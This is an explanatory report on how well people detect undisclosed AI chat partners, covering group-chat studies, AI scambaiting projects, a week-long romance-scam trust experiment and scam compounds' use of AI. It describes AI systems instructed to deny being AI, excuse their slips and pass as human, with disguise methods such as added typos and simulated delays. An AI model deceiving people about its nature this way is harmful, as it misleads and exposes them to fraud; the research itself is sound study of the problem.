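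After the chat, participants rated their two teammates and classified each as human, AI or not sure. They gave 1,572 verdicts.

| Teammate | "AI" | "Human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate is 0.317 (217 of 685) and the false alarm rate is 0.276 (245 of 887). Their z-values are −0.476 and −0.595, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.12. Yan and colleagues apply a small correction and report 0.117, with a plausible range from −0.007 to 0.257.

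In these rates, "not sure" counts as a failure to say "AI". Leaving out those answers or treating them as a sign of suspicion gives much the same result.

| Treatment of "not sure" | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not saying "AI" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 |
| Counted as suspicion | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 |

Leaving out the "not sure" answers raises both rates by about six points, so the gap between them hardly changes. People were unsure about AI and human teammates about equally often (16% and 17%), so their doubts didn't help tell the two apart either. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 54% of the time, slightly less than the 56% they would have scored by always answering "human".

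Yan and colleagues conclude that people did no better than chance. Their data are also consistent with a slight ability to tell AI from human teammates, but even a d′ of 0.257 would mean only about 55% accuracy with equal numbers of each. The ratings suggest that people did notice some difference. On a seven-point scale of how human each teammate seemed, AIs averaged 5.10 and humans 5.40, a gap too large to attribute to chance but too small to help much in judging any one teammate.

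Participants rated the supportive AIs 5.77 for supportiveness and the contrarian ones 4.47, so they had evidently paid attention to how their teammates behaved. The study did not include ELIZA to catch careless participants, but this comparison served a similar purpose.

People's trust in an AI teammate also depended on whether it was supportive or contrarian. Trust ratings averaged 5.47 for human teammates, 5.57 for supportive AIs and 4.87 for contrarian AIs, so the slightly lower trust in AIs overall came from the contrarian ones. A scammer would have little reason to use a contrarian AI at the start of a friendship.

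### Was the missing warning to blame?

The experiment had no comparison group that knew about the AIs, so it can't show how much a warning would have helped. In other experiments, judges who had a warning also did poorly against well-disguised systems, such as San Diego's casual version of GPT-4o.

The false alarm rate also raises doubts about how strongly the participants still assumed that everyone was human when they gave their verdicts. They called 28% of their human teammates AIs, and the players of "Human or Not?", who had been warned, made the same mistake about as often. Yan and colleagues found only a slight leaning towards "human", which is weak evidence for a strong default.

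The likely reason is that the final question offered "AI" as an answer, which would make people wonder about Kevin even if they had never considered that he might be a machine. Two of the tasks could also have made people think of AI, since one was about how to program a self-driving car and the other required a film plot about artificial general intelligence. However, detection did not differ reliably between the tasks.

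The 32% hit rate is therefore probably higher than the share of people who would have suspected an AI teammate without being asked. The truth-default idea is mainly about this unprompted suspicion, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also does not show what happens over a longer acquaintance, such as the week-long scam simulation in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

### Knowledge of AI and personal background

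Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant and looked for traits that went with higher scores. AI literacy, measured for 349 people, had a correlation of only 0.075 with detection, which could easily be chance. Personality, gender, age, education, employment and region did not predict skill either. They conclude that detection was uniformly poor and that the average did not mask a group of skilled detectors.

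That conclusion is too strong. Each person judged only two teammates, so luck affected the scores even more than in San Diego's five-minute games, where familiarity with chatbots also made no consistent difference. In the all-human groups and the groups with two AIs, both teammates were of the same kind, so those participants couldn't show that they could tell humans from AIs.

### The signs were there, but people used others

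Yan and colleagues checked whether the chats contained signs that people missed, as Zhao and colleagues did with short written answers. They measured features of each teammate's messages, such as vocabulary, tone and reply times, and used these features to train a simple statistical classifier to predict which teammates were AIs.

They tested it on groups with one AI and two humans, always using groups it had not seen in training. Given a random AI and a random human, it would rate the AI as more likely to be the machine about 98% of the time (an AUC of 0.983). When it had to pick the AI in each group, it was right in 95.3% of 149 groups, compared with a third for random guessing. It did just as well without any information about timing.

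The researchers then used the same features to predict which teammates people would call AIs. This time the score was 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the features that identified the AIs had very little to do with people's judgments.

The table compares the two analyses. "Function words" are small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "I". "Chatty words" are words used in casual conversation, such as "yeah" and "lol".

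| Feature of the messages | Effect on people's verdicts | Relation to the truth in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| More chatty words | Fewer "AI" verdicts | Strong sign of an AI |
| Slower replies | Fewer "AI" verdicts | No reliable relation |
| Fewer function words | No reliable effect | Strong sign of an AI |
| More positive tone | No reliable effect | Sign of an AI |
| More varied vocabulary | No reliable effect | Sign of an AI |

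Chattiness misled people most clearly. With the other features held equal, a teammate who was one standard deviation chattier than average had about 11 times the odds of being an AI, though that estimate is imprecise. Yet the odds that people would judge such a teammate to be an AI were about a fifth lower. The AIs had instructions to use casual language at least 90% of the time, and they seem to have overdone it. The Finnish judges made much the same mistake when they took colloquial language as proof that a writer was human.

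People also took quick replies as a sign of an AI, even though reply times did not reliably distinguish AIs from humans in the mixed groups. When Yan and colleagues analysed all the groups together, the AIs were, if anything, slower to reply.

Participants explained their verdicts in an average of 12 words, and about 60% of the explanations were general remarks about how human or fluent a teammate seemed. Words such as "fast", "quick", "repeating" and "script" were typical of explanations for "AI" verdicts, but the themes of the explanations were only weakly related to whether the verdicts were right. The evidence on seeming scripted is more limited than the evidence on speed, because the researchers did not directly measure how scripted the messages were.

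People's verdicts on whether a teammate was human did correlate with their ratings of how human and trustworthy the teammate seemed. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that people judge identity by their overall impression of someone. But part of the correlation is almost automatic, because rating how human someone seems is nearly the same task as saying whether they are human.

The classifier had a large advantage over the participants, who each had two teammates and no feedback. It was trained on hundreds of teammates labelled as human or AI, and all the AIs followed one of two very similar prompts. Its accuracy shows that these AIs' writing had consistent features, but not that the same features would identify an AI with different instructions. A formal writer like the one in the Canterbury test would probably use fewer chatty words than most people. "Chatty means AI" would therefore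 be a poor rule to teach the public, and people can't count function words during a conversation.

### When the AI plays the victim

Researchers also use undisclosed AI systems outside the laboratory, where the AI poses as a potential victim and chats with suspected scammers. They do this mainly to collect the bank accounts and cryptocurrency addresses that scammers use, so they rarely ask the scammers whether they think they are chatting with an AI. The scammers' behavior is still informative, because nobody has prompted them to think about AI.

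In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures on people breaking off a chat. They had GPT-4 pose as a curious customer to 53 Telegram accounts that offered paid sexual video chats, a trade that criminals also use for blackmail. Fifteen accounts never replied. Of the 38 that did, 30 gave payment details and eight (21%) broke off the chat before doing so. None of the eight said they were talking to a bot.

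The sellers' behaviour doesn't show whether they recognised the AI, although Yao and colleagues suppose that the eight had noticed it and that the 30 had accepted it as human. Sellers may stop replying for many reasons, and a seller who suspects a bot loses little by sending it a price and a payment code. The conversations were also short, typically about three rounds, and a researcher checked every message before it went out.

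Scammers were often suspicious in the longer conversations described in *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025). Over seven weeks, the study's system talked to 568 scammer accounts that had contacted its invented social media users. Most conversations included a question that tested whether the victim was genuine. One scammer said there were many fake people around and asked, "are you a real person?" Scammers requested a selfie in 20.1% of conversations. On WhatsApp, the system answered 83.7% of these requests with an AI-generated picture.

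The conversations averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. These averages leave out conversations of fewer than ten turns, so they exclude any scammer who immediately recognized the AI. Human supervisors checked each conversation at least once every ten scammer messages.

The scammers may not have been thinking of AI when they asked whether someone was real. They also have to watch out for people who waste their time on purpose, and for other scammers. Some sent "alaye", a codeword Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other. The AI replied that it didn't know the word, as a genuine victim probably would.

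Scammers know that fake victims exist, so unlike most targets, they always have a reason to be suspicious. But suspicion did not necessarily end the conversation. Spokoyny and colleagues think that scammers consider whether continuing is worthwhile, and an earlier project supports this. In Acharya, Sautter and colleagues' *ScamChatBot* (2024), a chatbot asked 450 fake support agents for help with a locked account. Some of them wanted to verify the victim by phone or live video. They typically spent about an hour on the conversation before realising that the victim was unlikely to pay.

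Other scammers missed or ignored an obvious reason for doubt, which was that they had never contacted the number texting them. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) had an AI reply to job offers that scammers had texted to other people, and 1,901 of the scammers answered. Pitumpe and Rahmati think scammers send so many messages that they don't keep track of who received them. The scammers' answers are weak evidence of how convincing the AI was later on, because a human stepped in whenever its replies looked artificial.

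*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed an email project in which letting people edit an AI's messages to scammers made no detectable difference to the results. For 120 days, operators sent the AI's messages unedited, and 30.9% of the scammers who replied gave account details. For another 34 days, operators could edit the messages first, and the figure was 34.0%. The AI's own wording was evidently good enough to keep many scammers interested.

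Acharya and colleagues estimate that 28.4% of the scammers in their study used some form of automatic text generation, so some may not have been reading closely, or at all. Scammers could also become more careful if AI victims became common. In a simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026), simulated scammers abandoned under 1% of conversations when 5% of victims were AIs, and 78% when 80% were.

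These projects show that people will keep talking to an undisclosed AI, sometimes for weeks, but not that they believe it is human. A scammer with doubts may carry on because the victim might still pay, and a target with doubts may do so because they enjoy the company or hope the stranger is genuine.

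## A week of messages from an AI that followed a scammer's playbook

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection or friendship by text over weeks and then steers the target into a fake investment. The experiment closest to this kind of fraud appears in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which Gilad Gressel and colleagues posted in December 2025 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. For a week, an AI and trained people used tactics from scammers' manuals to win the trust of participants who didn't know an AI was involved. The team also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations about how the operations work and where they use AI.

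### Two partners for seven days

The researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from the first author's university and its networks, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Ten withdrew. The other 22 ranged in age from 18 to over 65 and came from 12 countries.

Each participant had two partners on WhatsApp, one human and one AI, and agreed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. They could send only English text. Nobody told them that either partner was an AI.

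The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. The human and AI partners played similar characters, always of the opposite sex to the participant, and had a plan for each day that moved from small talk to more personal subjects. The conversations stayed platonic.

The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It wrote short, casual messages with occasional mistakes, didn't reply instantly, and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. It had instructions to deny being an AI.

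On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The request stood in for the moment when a scammer sends a target to a fake investment platform. Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted each partner, and only afterwards learned about the AI.

### More trust in the AI

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007), but the difference was clearer on some scales than on others.

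| Scale | What the questions were about | Size of the AI's lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would listen and respect a confidence | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats felt close and eased loneliness | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Whether the participant trusted the partner and felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
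| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The lead is the average gap between each participant's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, an overall lead of 0.64 would mean about three quarters of the participants trusted the AI more.

The AI did best on questions about listening and closeness. Trust in the partner is probably nearer to what a scammer needs, and the AI's lead on the scale that measured it most directly could be due to chance. But all the differences favoured the AI, and 22 people are too few to rule out a real difference on any of the scales.

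Gressel and colleagues also compare these scores with participants' general trust in other people, and conclude that the human partners raised trust modestly and the AI raised it much more. This comparison is weak because the questions about general trust, such as whether most salespeople describe their products honestly, differed from those about the partners. The comparison between the human and AI partners is sounder because participants answered the same questions about both.

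The AI also got more people to install its app. About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test of it. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, p is 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18.

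The requests also differed in that the human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app it claimed to have helped improve. Some people who have no use for a puzzle app might try a productivity app, especially as a favour to a friend who had worked on it. The researchers could have checked this by swapping the apps for half the participants.

Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants good reason to think the apps were safe. The 46% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would install an app for a stranger, and an even worse estimate of how many would hand over their savings.

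Participants also wrote more to the AI than to the human partner, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for the gap. It reports that 70% to 80% of their messages went to the AI, which would be 2.3 to 4 times as many as the human partner received. It also describes the difference as nearly twofold, which would make the AI's share about two thirds. Some of the extra messages may have been replies to a partner who wrote more often.

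### What the AI was competing with

Several participants praised the AI as attentive and kind. One called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive". An AI can reply attentively to every message, while the human partners were doing an assigned task that may not have interested them much.

Gressel and colleagues think the human partners in their study probably did worse than a criminal operation would, because real scammers have months of practice and many work under threat of punishment. That is plausible, but real scammers also have far less time for each target. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar and had to pose as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at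 once and had four days to make each of them fall in love. An attentive AI might have a larger advantage over someone in his position than over a university employee.

The ten withdrawals add some uncertainty. According to the paper, people left because they lacked time or interest, but some may have lost interest because they found one of their partners dull or odd. If all ten had refused both apps, the installation rates would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans.

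The researchers expect university volunteers to know more about technology than most scam targets, so they suggest other people may be easier to deceive. But the volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first strange message. The experiment measured how much trust an AI could build with people who stayed for a week, but can't show how many would have stayed without the daily minimum.

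### Doubts that ordinary excuses settled

Some participants wondered during the week whether their AI partner was human. Gressel and colleagues report that they usually became suspicious because it seemed to know so much, which judges in San Diego had also treated as a sign of a machine. Nearly all the participants who mentioned doubts still decided they were talking to a person.

One participant became suspicious because the replies were so nice and caring, and asked the partner whether he was using AI to write them. He said he was typing between work projects. The participant believed him, and came to picture a programmer who worked from home, missed his parents and got bored. After learning that the partner was an AI, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

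The AI also made mistakes that might have exposed it. It forgot one participant's name and sometimes introduced itself again to the same person. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

These excuses probably worked because people do forget names, work from home and answer messages between tasks. Someone who already believes a partner is human needs only a plausible human reason to excuse a slip. After several days of friendly conversation, it may also feel rude to keep doubting a partner.

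A scam victim the researchers interviewed described a similar exchange about a different doubt. The victim refused for a long time to invest and told the scammer it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. In both cases, people raised their doubt with the person who had caused it, and that person had an answer ready.

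The paper doesn't report how many of the 22 participants had doubts, so the share who fully believed in their partner is unknown. The researchers couldn't ask everyone about AI during the week without giving the experiment away, so they know only about the doubts that people raised in the chats or mentioned later. The final questionnaire asked how surprised participants were and whether they had been convinced that the AI was human, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

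### Why 20 of 22 could pick out the AI afterwards

After the trust questions, participants read that one of their two partners had been an AI and had to say which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. If all 22 had guessed, they would have scored that well about once in 16,500 tries. The true accuracy for people like these is probably between about 71% and 99%.

This was in effect a three-party test held after the conversations had ended, and the AI's win rate was only 9%. People had trusted the AI more than a human for a week, but they almost always identified it once they were asked.

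Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. On their account, participants had overlooked or excused oddities, and saw them as clear signs of a machine only after learning that an AI had been present. They note that scam victims, too, often recognise warning signs only after they learn of the deception.

Hindsight bias could easily explain why the signs felt obvious afterwards, but it explains less well why people picked the right partner, because they did not yet know which one was the AI. If they had merely read signs of a machine into ordinary messages, they should have found them about as often in the human's chats. The two conversations must have differed in some way that participants could recall and use.

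Another reading is that being asked to compare the partners helped participants. They had no earlier reason to compare the two conversations, and when they did, the answer was fairly clear. If so, asking them the same question a few days earlier might have protected them from the request on the seventh day.

The wording of the reveal complicates both readings because it described the AI as "designed to build trust" and mentioned romance-baiting scams. A participant could have used that as a clue and named whichever partner had been warmer, without noticing anything machine-like. The participants also knew that exactly one partner was an AI.

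To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the question before the app request. On the sixth day, they could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that some partners in the study might be AI systems, then ask them to judge each of their own partners. The other half would receive no message. Some people in both groups should have two human partners or two AI partners, so that nobody could succeed just by guessing which of the two was the AI.

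If prompting people to compare helps, those who get the prompt should call the AIs machines much more often than they call the humans machines, and should install the AI's app less often than people who get no prompt. If hindsight is the better explanation, they should keep excusing the oddities until they learn for certain that an AI was involved. Researchers could measure the effect of the reveal's wording by omitting the remark about building trust for some participants.

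Existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that prompting people to consider whether they are chatting with an AI would be enough. The San Diego judges knew to consider this from the start, yet most still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human. However, their conversations lasted only minutes, and a week of messages gives an AI many more chances to make a revealing mistake. The participant who asked about AI-written replies did so unprompted, but accepted a simple denial.

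Even if a prompt did work, part of the benefit might come from having a human to compare the AI with. Under the usual assumptions, a judge who is right 91% of the time when comparing two partners would be right about 83% of the time when judging one alone. That would still be far better than most judges have managed against well-disguised AIs, but the calculation assumes that participants noticed something about the AI itself. If they instead reasoned that the warmer partner must be the AI, someone with only one partner couldn't use the same method.

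### What insiders said about the work

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia to find out how close real scams are to this experiment. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and protected them by taking notes instead of recording the interviews.

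According to the insiders, low-level workers send the first messages, drop targets who seem poor or sceptical, and build trust with the rest. When a target is ready to invest, a senior colleague takes over the account. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers like this.

The paper's figure that text conversation makes up 87% of the labour comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, where that share worked on first contact and trust-building, largely from scripts. The other 13% handled management, the final extraction of money, laundering and technical systems. Other operations may divide the work differently, and the figure shows how many jobs AI could affect, not how many it has replaced.

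From late 2024, the team asked specifically about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish the tone of drafts, translate messages, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. One said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English". Workers could also ask for the style of an upper-class professional, or reach targets in languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian.

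The 34 were not a random sample, so the real share of scammers who use ChatGPT is probably below 100%. But all 34 gave the same answer, so the practice probably wasn't rare in the kinds of compound they came from.

Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as AI-written variations on the first greeting or one worker using AI to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage or a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier to run, though they think people will still control the final stage. They also found that the AI systems they tested would deny being AI and that standard message filters did not detect this type of scam.

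### How operations have used AI since then

Di Girolamo (2026) analysed two sets of software tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described using. The analysis, *Deceptive by Design*, was done for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates conflict and organised crime. One set, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker chat in over 100 languages from a single program, and supervisors can read the conversations in Chinese. Workers can also load its GPT-4-based chatbot with knowledge about a profession, which could help someone with little education pass as a specialist.

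A program in the other set, SCRM Champion, offers automatic replies and suggested follow-up messages across 15 platforms. It also shows whether another worker has already contacted a target. Di Girolamo worked mainly from the software, its advertising and interviews, so his findings are better evidence of what these tools can do than of how often workers let them answer without checking the replies. The company behind SCRM Champion announced in December 2025 that it was shutting down.

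With tools like these, a target may be chatting with both a worker who chooses whom to pursue and what to ask for, and an AI that supplies some or all of the words. Experiments that ask judges to choose between "human" and "AI" have no correct answer for such a partner. Clues such as a worker's poor English or a sudden change of style after a handover between workers may disappear when every message goes through the same model.

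Reports from AI companies show a similar mixture. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the scam networks it had disrupted were fitting AI into existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated operation, probably based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia with advertisements for a fake dating service. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist held the first conversation and directed men to Telegram, where human workers took over, using ChatGPT and some automation. A "mentor" later pressed the targets for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

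OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets, including long romantic conversations. They also used it to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation, so the network evidently still wanted people to do the chatting.

The clearest sign of large-scale automation comes from September 2026, when KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported that Anthropic had found a network of more than 20 fake dating apps. Over 4,700 AI personas had interacted with at least 25,000 people, and the network handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If all those messages came from conversations with these 25,000 people, the average was about 94 per person, far more than an opening greeting.

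This goes well beyond the trials insiders had described by 2025, although it is a different kind of fraud. The operators controlled the apps, so they didn't have to approach strangers elsewhere and persuade them to switch platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases were chosen because they were notable and novel, so the network does not show how common automated romance scams have become.

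## What the advice to watch for scripted, evasive or unnatural replies is worth

Official advice on romance and investment scams describes two kinds of warning sign. One is in how a person writes, such as vague answers, repeated phrases or odd English. The other is in what the person does, such as refusing to meet or asking for money. AI mainly affects the first kind, because it can change the wording of a message far more easily than it can remove a scammer's need for money.

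### What agencies, police, banks and dating apps advise

The Australian Banking Association's *Fake love, real losses, banks warn of surge in AI romance scams* (2026) states the advice most plainly: "Vague and repetitive answers could indicate you're chatting to a chatbot." *Romance scams*, from Ireland's consumer agency, the CCPC, also lists vague answers to questions about the person's life as a warning sign. Surrey Police, in England, warn that fraudsters may not reveal much about themselves "that you can check or verify". The dating app Hinge's *6 tips for safer dating* suggests asking personal questions to expose "superficial responses". *Spotting Romance Fraud*, from Britain's Neighbourhood Watch, lists poor grammar and spelling. The bank Barclays (2023) warned that someone who replies within seconds might be a "spam bot".

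All six also warn about requests for money, and other organisations focus on requests and behaviour. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, gives three signs that apply "AI or not": the person can't meet, asks for money, and says how to pay. The dating app Bumble warns about matches who keep finding reasons not to call or meet, even if they sound legitimate. Australia's Scamwatch page *Spot the signs of a relationship scam* adds early declarations of love, pressure to move to another app, and telling the target not to talk to anyone else. The closest it comes to a warning about how messages are written is "Watch for things that don't add up."

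Some of these bodies doubt that people can notice an AI at all. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Swipe Left on Love Bots* (2025) describes chatbots as nearly impossible for unsuspecting people to detect, and none of its red flags concern writing style. The Australian Federal Police's *ClickFit* mentions chatbots but lists signs of AI only for images, voices and video. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) explains why, warning that AI can correct the human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) reports that the FBI warned again about criminals' use of generative AI that February.

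The Australian banks' notice advises people to look out for vague, repetitive answers, but also warns of AI-driven conversations that feel "personal and authentic". Both descriptions may be accurate, because crude and convincing bots can operate at the same time, but the advice only helps against the crude ones.

In a survey by the security software company McAfee, people said that scripted, repetitive, instant or flawless replies had shown them they were dealing with a bot or a fake profile, according to Security Boulevard's *AI is Supercharging Romance Scams with Deepfakes and Bots* (2026). The survey shows which signs people trust, but it gives little evidence of how well those signs work, because anyone who never suspected a bot couldn't have reported any clues, and those who did suspect one may have been wrong.

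### Scripted replies

Human scammers often worked from scripts. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a Malaysian who was trafficked to a compound in Myanmar recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". According to Lloyds Bank's *Romance scams*, scammers send the same messages to many people to increase their chances of a reply. Early dating bots were even more limited. An older guide, *Could Your Tinder Match Be a Scam Bot?*, describes bots that made a few canned, flirtatious remarks, then sent a link to malware or asked for credit card details.

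A worker can now paste the target's messages into ChatGPT and get a reply that fits the conversation. Some insiders also described using AI to vary the "wrong number" texts that start many scams, so a target who searches online for the exact wording may find nothing. The overall scam still follows a script. In the week-long experiment, the AI had an agenda for each day, based on scammers' manuals. But a person who sees only one conversation can't easily tell a planned friendship from one that is simply going well.

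Repetition can still expose a weak system. The small model that pupils played against at the American summer camp tended to repeat itself. But people repeat themselves too, especially in small talk. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, the reasons people gave for their judgments, such as that a teammate seemed scripted, had little to do with whether they were right.

A copied message is better evidence of fraud than of AI. If a target finds that three other people received the same declaration of love and posted it online, the sender is very probably a scammer, whether a person or a program pasted the text. Finding no copy is much weaker evidence that the sender is honest.

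### Evasive replies

Early bots were evasive because they couldn't understand questions. The older Tinder guide warned that bots wouldn't answer directly unless they had a sophisticated conversation engine, which anyone can now use.

Human scammers had a different reason to be evasive, as an invented life is hard to keep consistent. Irish police advice reported by Her.ie (2022) included watching for people who avoid personal questions. Some operations reduced the problem by inventing lives that few targets would ask about. A trafficking survivor interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly because most men wouldn't ask for many details about it.

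A language model can invent a specific answer immediately. The AI in the week-long experiment posed as either a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, with hobbies, a family and past relationships. It had instructions to reveal these details gradually. The last 20 messages and a summary of each day's chat helped it stay consistent.

The best support for watching for evasive replies comes from experiments. In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side tests, judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions, although some of that accuracy may come from catching ELIZA, a simple chatbot. But specific answers don't prove that a partner is human. One judge wrongly picked LLaMA, which had no persona prompt, over a real person because "they gave specific answers instead of more vague answers".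 Evasiveness may help expose a crude bot, but it is less clear that it exposes a good language model.

Honest people can also be evasive, like the human witness in the 2024 two-party test who wouldn't say where they had grown up. Official advice encourages holding back in this way. Surrey Police tell people never to send personal information to someone they have met online, and the FBI gives similar advice about sensitive information. Two strangers who both follow this advice may find each other suspicious.

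Contradictions should be a better warning sign than reluctance to answer, because an honest person has no invented story to forget. Scamwatch and the Australian Federal Police both recommend looking for answers that don't add up. The AI in the week-long experiment made such mistakes, such as introducing itself twice, but participants accepted its excuses. In the Finnish test, only nine judgements relied on consistency, too few to show whether it helps. To use this sign, people have to treat an excuse as a reason to keep checking, which is hard with someone who has become a friend.

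### Unnatural replies

Advice to watch for unnatural replies once mostly meant watching for bad English. Neighbourhood Watch says many scams start overseas, so people should be suspicious of someone who claims to be from the UK but writes as if English is not their first language. According to NatWest's *How AI is changing the game for financial scams*, investment scammers sometimes made spelling mistakes on purpose so they could concentrate on people who overlooked them, who were also unlikely to notice later warning signs. If that is right, checking for spelling mistakes mainly protected people the scammers were willing to lose.

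Bad English is a much less useful warning sign now that scammers can use AI to translate and polish their messages. *AI is making scams hard to spot. Here's how to protect yourself*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, lists typing errors among the old red flags that have mostly vanished. Some people now look for the opposite, and McAfee's respondents counted flawless replies as a clue. Anyone who finds both bad and perfect English suspicious will suspect many people who are not scammers.

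Scammers can also add mistakes back into AI-written messages. In the week-long experiment, software split the AI's long replies into several short messages, loosened the punctuation and added small typing errors. It also simulated typing time and added random delays of minutes, so Barclays' warning about instant replies would not help people detect it. Reply speed was also a poor guide to who was an AI in Yan and colleagues' group chats.

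The students who judged GPT-4o in San Diego often cited unnatural replies or a lack of personality when they gave an "AI" verdict. Rathi and colleagues include two conversations in which this kind of reasoning failed. In one, the judge was 100% confident that a real person was an AI because the replies were "too robotic" and because nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends. In the other, the judge was 100% confident that GPT-4o was human because it used abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob", but the researchers had told it to write informally.

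Two examples can't show how often this happens, but casual language also misled the Finnish judges and Yan and colleagues' participants. Unnatural wording has the weakest support of the three signs, because a persona prompt can get an AI to copy what people think of as natural writing.

### How much a suspicion should change a target's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how much a sign or a verdict should change someone's mind. It is how much more often the sign appears with one kind of partner than with the other. For a judge's suspicion, this is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate:

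likelihood ratio = hit rate ÷ false alarm rate

A ratio of 1 means judges suspect AIs and humans equally often, so their suspicion doesn't help identify AIs. A ratio below 1 means a suspected partner is less likely to be an AI than before the judge suspected it. In San Diego's live two-party test with students, the hit rate was 60% and the false alarm rate was 29%, so the ratio was about 2.1.

The chance that a suspected stranger is an AI also depends on what share of strangers are AIs. Suppose 1,000 strangers send messages and 100 of them are AIs, though the real share could be much higher or lower. A target who suspected AIs and humans at the same rates as the students would suspect 60 of the 100 AIs and 261 of the 900 humans. Only 60 of these 321 suspects, or 19%, would be AIs.

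Multiplying odds gives the same answer. Before the conversation, the odds that a stranger is an AI are 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 2.07 gives odds of about 0.23 to 1, which is a probability of 19%.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The last column gives the share of AIs among the strangers who did not arouse suspicion.

| Where the rates come from | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | AIs suspected | Humans suspected | AIs among suspects | AIs among the rest |
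|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live student judges, all AI witnesses | 60% | 29% | 2.07 | 60 | 261 | 19% | 6% |
| Group chats with no warning | 31.7% | 27.6% | 1.15 | 32 | 248 | 11% | 9% |
| Live student judges, casual GPT-4o | 24% | 29% | 0.83 | 24 | 261 | 8% | 11% |
| Students reading the chats, casual GPT-4o | 16% | 27% | 0.59 | 16 | 243 | 6% | 11% |

Even in the first row, about four out of five suspects are human, and that row overstates the value of suspicion because its AI witnesses include ELIZA and several poorly disguised versions of GPT-4o. In the second row, suspicion raises the chance that a stranger is an AI only from 10% to 11%. With the casual GPT-4o, suspects are less likely to be AIs than strangers picked at random. The third row rests on only 63 games with that witness, so the true ratio could be 1 or slightly above, but the readers' verdicts in the fourth row are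 firmer evidence that humans were more likely to be suspected than this AI.

Suspicions would be right more often if more of the strangers were AIs. If 500 of the 1,000 were, 67% of suspects in the first row would be AIs, and 45% in the third, though the likelihood ratios would stay the same. To raise the chance that a stranger is an AI from 10% to 50%, a target would need a likelihood ratio of 9, for example by suspecting 90% of AIs but only 10% of humans.

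These ratios are for whole verdicts, in which judges combined everything they noticed. A single sign could distinguish AIs from humans better than that. To calculate its ratio, we would need to know how often the sign appeared with AIs and how often with humans. Jones and Bergen's figures don't include this for question handling. They only give how often verdicts were right when judges mentioned it.

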